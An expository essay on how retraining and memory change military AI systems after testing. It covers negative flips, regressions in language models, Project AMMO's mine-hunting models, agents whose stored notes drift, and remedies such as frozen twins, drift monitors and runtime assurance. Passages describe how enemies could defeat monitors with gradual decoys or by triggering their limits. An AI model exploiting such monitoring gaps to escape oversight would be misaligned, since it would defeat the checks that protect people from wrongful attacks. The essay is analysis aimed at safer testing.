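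*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often an updated model gets pictures wrong that the old model got right. It used ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures in 1,000 categories, and trained a model on half the categories and a larger replacement on all of them. On the original categories, the error rate fell from 25.55% to 22.32%, but 6.14% of the pictures were newly wrong. When the replacement was the same size as the old model, the error rate on those categories rose to 28.40% and 9.15% of the pictures were newly wrong, even though the replacement had been trained on those categories too. An army that adds supply trucks to a tank-recognition model could similarly make it worse at recognising tanks.

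Developers can reduce the problem. Ricci and colleagues favoured the original categories in training and made the new model imitate correct answers from two other models, one of them the old model. For the larger replacement, this cut new mistakes from 6.14% to 3.79%, which is still nearly 950 of the 25,000 test pictures in the original categories. It also lowered the overall error rate on those categories.

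*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports a high rate of new mistakes even when developers retrain on old and new data together. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) warns that several training runs on the same data can produce different models, so testers need to test the exact model the army will field. An update can also make a model easier to attack without changing any of its answers on ordinary pictures. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes pictures that both versions classify correctly but that an attacker can alter so that only the new one misclassifies them.

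Updated language models also fail on some problems that their older versions solved. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared five pairs of successive models whose average scores rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one programming test, the old versions solved 43 to 125 problems, and their replacements failed on 10 to 17 of those. Sheng and Lu also tested whether signals such as low confidence or strong disagreement with the old version could predict new mistakes, but no signal worked for every task and every update.

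They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they discuss showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, because the old model also brings back mistakes that the new one had corrected.

A more cautious option is for the weapon to carry both versions and hold its fire when they disagree. In the example, both models are wrong on only 10 pictures, so the drone would act on 10 mistakes instead of 40. But it would also hold back on 70 pictures, including 40 that the new model got right. The drone would need roughly twice the computing power for recognition, and both models might still misidentify a caged tractor. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) studies a similar trade-off for models that answer questions about pictures. Its method lets a model decline to answer but limits how many correct answers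 it may lose by doing so.

### Forgetting and recorded tests

A model that learns from new data can lose what it learned before. In the worst case, called catastrophic forgetting, new learning replaces nearly all of the original training. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that a system learning in service may forget how to handle rare but highly important situations if it doesn't encounter them in routine use.

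An average score can hide this as well. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 test pictures show tank crews surrendering, and the old model recognises all of them. Developers then retrain it on recent pictures, taken during a winter in which nobody surrendered, and the new version recognises none. If the new version also corrects 20 of the old one's mistakes about ordinary tanks, accuracy still rises from 95% to 96%. Testers therefore need a separate result for each important situation, and enough pictures of the rare ones to make that result meaningful.

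Recordings of earlier flights are a cheap source of such pictures, but because a drone's software aims its camera, they contain only what the old model pointed it at. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, using AI models that zoom in on parts of a computer screen before clicking. They tested a new model on close-ups chosen by an old model and compared the results with those it achieved when choosing its own. Testing with the recorded close-ups underestimated the new model's performance mainly in the 3.7% to 18.4% of tasks where none of them contained the click target.

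Zhang and colleagues hoped to learn when a zooming method that had helped the old model would start to harm the new one. No method clearly went from helping to harming, so they could not test whether recordings would reveal such a change. Drone testers would be wise to combine recordings with fresh flights, or with simulations in which the new model controls the camera.

### Project AMMO

In 2022 the US Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) began working to speed up retraining of the models that underwater drones use to recognise mines. According to Verdict, they were concerned that the models were inaccurate and slow to adapt to enemy attacks or changing environments. The supplier Latent AI quotes a DIU official as saying that the sea floor in the Red Sea looks different from the one off Hawaii, and that enemy tactics change constantly.

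Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that Project AMMO cut the time to update a model from six months to a few days, a 97% reduction that the Navy demonstrated at an exercise in autumn 2023. In *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs*, Domino, one of the project's contractors, reports separate reductions for retraining, from 12 months to 6 days, and for deployment to the drones, from 6 months to 6 days.

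A DIU official credited the project with halving the time needed to search the sea floor for mines, and gCaptain reports that the Navy was exploring whether the technology could identify enemy ships and planes. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) describes an award that widened the work beyond mines. A further contract is worth up to $99.7 million. ARY News' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* reports that the software lets the Navy monitor models in the field, identify failures and send corrections.

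These accounts are mostly about speed. They don't give the models' error rates before and after retraining, or describe the tests a new model must pass before the Navy loads it onto a drone. The Navy may well run such tests without publicising them.

More frequent updates are not necessarily more dangerous. Suppose each update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault, which the next update always removes. With two updates a year, the chance of at least one fault in a year is about 4%, and each fault lasts six months. With an update every six days, the chance is about 70%, but each fault lasts six days. In both cases, the weapon would run a faulty model for an average of about seven days a year. If nobody notices the faults, however, the next update may not remove them, and frequent updates will let them accumulate.

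When a mine-hunting drone mistakes a rock for a mine, someone usually checks and finds the error, but when it misses a real mine, nobody may know until a ship hits it. Retraining data from the field could therefore contain many corrected false alarms and hardly any missed mines, which might teach the model to report fewer real mines as well as fewer false ones. To prevent this, testers could place dummy mines in known locations and try each new model on them.

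The Navy also expects to need many models, and registries that record which one to use in which environment, according to GovCIO Media's *Navy Needs Machine Learning to ‘Operate at the Wet Edge’*. A crew that loads the Hawaii model for a mission in the Red Sea could get bad results even though both models passed their tests.

### When evidence goes out of date without a new version

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 test practices, drawn from 26 mostly American, British and NATO documents, and asked whether they would work for AI agents in military command. They found that established methods rely on eight assumptions that such agents weaken. One is that test results remain valid until someone declares a change to the system. Under the rules for patches, for example, a new release triggers regression tests.

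An agent with stored memory can change its behaviour without any declared change. Suppose an agent notes on Monday that the caged vehicles beside a mill are probably tanks. On Tuesday it summarises its notes and leaves out "probably". On Thursday it recommends an attack on a caged tractor there. The model and software are still the ones that passed the tests, so nobody has a reason to test again. The officer on duty may not know that the identification was a guess. Clearing the memory every night would return the agent to its tested condition, but would also remove the history that makes it useful to the next watch.

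To detect such changes, Richard and colleagues suggest first running the agent many times on the same task with the same memory, to measure how much its answers normally vary. Testers could then keep a "frozen twin", a copy with the memory the agent had when it passed its tests, and give the twin and the agent in service the same sample of live data. If their answers differ by more than the normal variation, the stored memory has probably changed the agent's behaviour. Testers can look for the cause by altering one part of the memory at a time. Correcting it can be difficult, because deleting a note does not delete later summaries based on it or copies that other agents have made.

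The twin shows that behaviour has changed but not whether the change is bad, because an agent with a memory is meant to give different advice once it has learned where the enemy is.

Richard and colleagues conclude that testers can't support broad claims about such agents but might support narrower ones as test methods mature. For example, testers might claim that an agent can recommend how to distribute repair crews in one region, using listed sources of data. They also propose that someone should be responsible for the remaining uncertainty and that approvals should have expiry conditions. An approval might lapse after 30 days, when someone connects a new source of data, or when the agent and its twin disagree too often. They acknowledge that how much disagreement is too much is still an open question. They based their conclusions on an analysis of documents and the properties of agents,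 and did not test any military system.

They also study command systems, and some weapons don't have the problem they describe. A drone that flies once, with a fixed model and no data from earlier flights, starts its mission in its tested condition. But the argument applies to any weapon whose stored information affects whom it attacks. A reusable drone might keep a map of places where it has seen tanks and search those places less cautiously the next time. Patriot's clock is an even simpler case, because its growing count moved the system's search area even though the program hadn't changed. A munition with fixed software can also depend indirectly on an agent's memory if the agent chooses the area the munition searches.

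### Comparing the remedies

Armed forces could combine several methods of controlling these changes. In war they have to expect little feedback, broken radio links and an enemy who tries to deceive the system:

| Remedy | Little feedback | Lost communications | False data from the enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the model between tested releases | Nobody may notice that it is outdated | Still works | Cannot retrain the weapon, but the enemy can keep using the same trick |
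| Monitor for drift | Can detect unusual conditions, but misses many errors | Only checks on board still work | May accept slow changes as normal |
| Release in stages, with a way back | Finds common faults, not rare ones | Weapons out of contact keep the bad version | The enemy can wait for the full release |
| Runtime assurance | Needs none | Still works | Helps if the monitor's own sensors are reliable |
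| Approve changes in advance | Depends on good test data | Works if approval comes before the mission | Corrupted training data may pass the agreed tests |

Drift monitoring means watching for gradual changes in a system's inputs or behaviour. Inputs are easier to monitor, because software can detect that the pictures now contain snow without any information about whether the drone attacked the right vehicles. To detect errors, somebody has to find out what the drone hit. Suppose a drone's rate of wrongful attacks rises to 1 in 100 flights, but investigators learn the outcome of only one flight in ten. On average, they would discover the first wrongful attack after 1,000 flights, by which time about ten would have occurred.

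Monitors can also look for odd behaviour, such as a rise in the number of attacks per flight. They need a standard for comparison, and Richard and colleagues warn that a standard which updates itself can adjust to a slow decline and hide it. If an alarm compares each week with the last and sounds only when the attack rate rises by 10%, a steady rise of 5% a week will double the rate in about 14 weeks without triggering it. An enemy could exploit this by changing its decoys gradually. Also comparing against a fixed standard, such as the attack rate in the original tests, would reveal the total change.

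Releasing a new model to a few drones first, while keeping the option to restore the old one, works for obvious faults. But if the new model attacks a tractor on 1 flight in 100, ten trial flights have only about a 10% chance of revealing the fault. The army could learn more by running the new model in the background on many drones while the old one makes the decisions. Analysts would need to examine only the cases in which the models disagree, which were 70 of the 1,000 pictures in the earlier example, but they would miss the 10 that both models got wrong. Restoring the old model may also not solve the problem, because the battlefield may have changed and the enemy may have learned to defeat that model.

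Runtime assurance puts a simple, tested monitor around the learned software that can intervene when needed. The X-62A's safety limits worked this way. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a monitor that can take control and guide a system to a safe condition, however complex its software is. A tank-hunting drone's monitor could check that the drone is inside its area, its time has not run out, and it has watched a vehicle for three seconds before attacking. These checks stay the same when the model changes, so testers don't have to start again after every retraining.

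But a simple monitor can't tell a tank from a tractor, which is why the drone needs the learned model. The monitor can limit the damage, for instance by allowing no more than two attacks per flight, but 500 drones with the same faulty model could still attack 1,000 tractors. The guidebook also notes that engineers find it hard to define the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, and that the monitor itself needs to be verified. An enemy who learns the monitor's limits might trigger them to make the drones stop attacking.

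Regulators could also approve some changes in advance. Richard and colleagues point to the US Food and Drug Administration, which lets medical device makers agree with it on a limited range of future modifications. A similar plan for the drone might allow developers to retrain it on new pictures of tanks and tractors, but not to add types of target or lower the confidence level required for an attack. The plan would also set out the tests for each new version. This could prevent arguments about whether a retrained version differs "substantially" from the approved one.

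One of those tests could limit new mistakes. If the plan requires evidence that the new version will attack fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the tractors that the old one left alone, the zero-failure rule requires the new version to make no mistakes on 2,995 independent pictures of such tractors. A test set becomes less useful each time testers use it, so they would need new pictures for each update. If developers sent out an update every six days, testers would need about 180,000 new pictures a year.

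Such plans are easier to use in medicine, where hospitals can often find out later whether a diagnosis was right and no enemy is looking for the device's weaknesses. A military plan would need an expiry date and a rule for suspending it when the enemy changes tactics. A drone could be programmed not to attack after its approval expires, even if it has lost contact. The enemy might then try to jam its updates until the approval expired, so commanders would have to decide whether a disabled weapon is safer than an outdated one.

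### Whether to bar learning in the field

The strongest reason to bar weapons from learning in the field is that each one could become a different weapon. Suppose 1,000 identical drones each fly 20 times without attacking a tractor. Together, the 20,000 flights are evidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 6,700. If each drone has been learning from its own flights, testers can't simply combine their records, and 20 flights are only evidence that a particular drone's failure rate is below about 14%. Even that limit assumes that learning didn't change the drone during those flights. A legal reviewer would have the same difficulty, because the version reviewed might no longer exist.

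The drone also has poor information to learn from. If it attacks a vehicle and sees it burn, it may count this as a success whether the vehicle was a tank or a tractor. An enemy could put out decoy tanks that don't burn, so that the drone learns to ignore real tanks that look like them. Developers at a base can make similar mistakes, but they have time to compare the data with other sources and test the update before any weapon uses it.

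A weapon that never changes, however, may be easy to beat. The Department of Defense guidebook argues that trustworthy systems able to learn could have significant advantages over static ones, which respond predictably to enemy actions. It lists failing to use dynamic learning as a possible cause of weak or exploitable systems, alongside the danger of using it badly. If an enemy finds a netting pattern that fools every drone, a frozen model will keep failing until someone replaces it. Manual 5000.101 requires testers to describe how a system's behaviour emerges as it learns, so American policy does not treat such learning as forbidden.

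Retraining at a base gives much of the same benefit, and Project AMMO suggests that the delay can be days instead of months. That is still too slow for some tasks, such as finding a radio frequency that the enemy is not jamming. Richard and colleagues describe a compromise in which developers freeze the parts of a system that control action and let other parts adapt. For example, a drone could learn which frequencies work while its model for recognising tanks stays fixed.

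For now, it seems better to bar field learning in the parts that select and attack targets, because a wrong lesson there can kill people before anyone has tested it. Tests should also check whether learning in other parts affects targeting. If a drone learns to avoid brown fields, for example, it may take a new route over a village, where its unchanged recognition model will have to classify many more people whom the drone must not attack.
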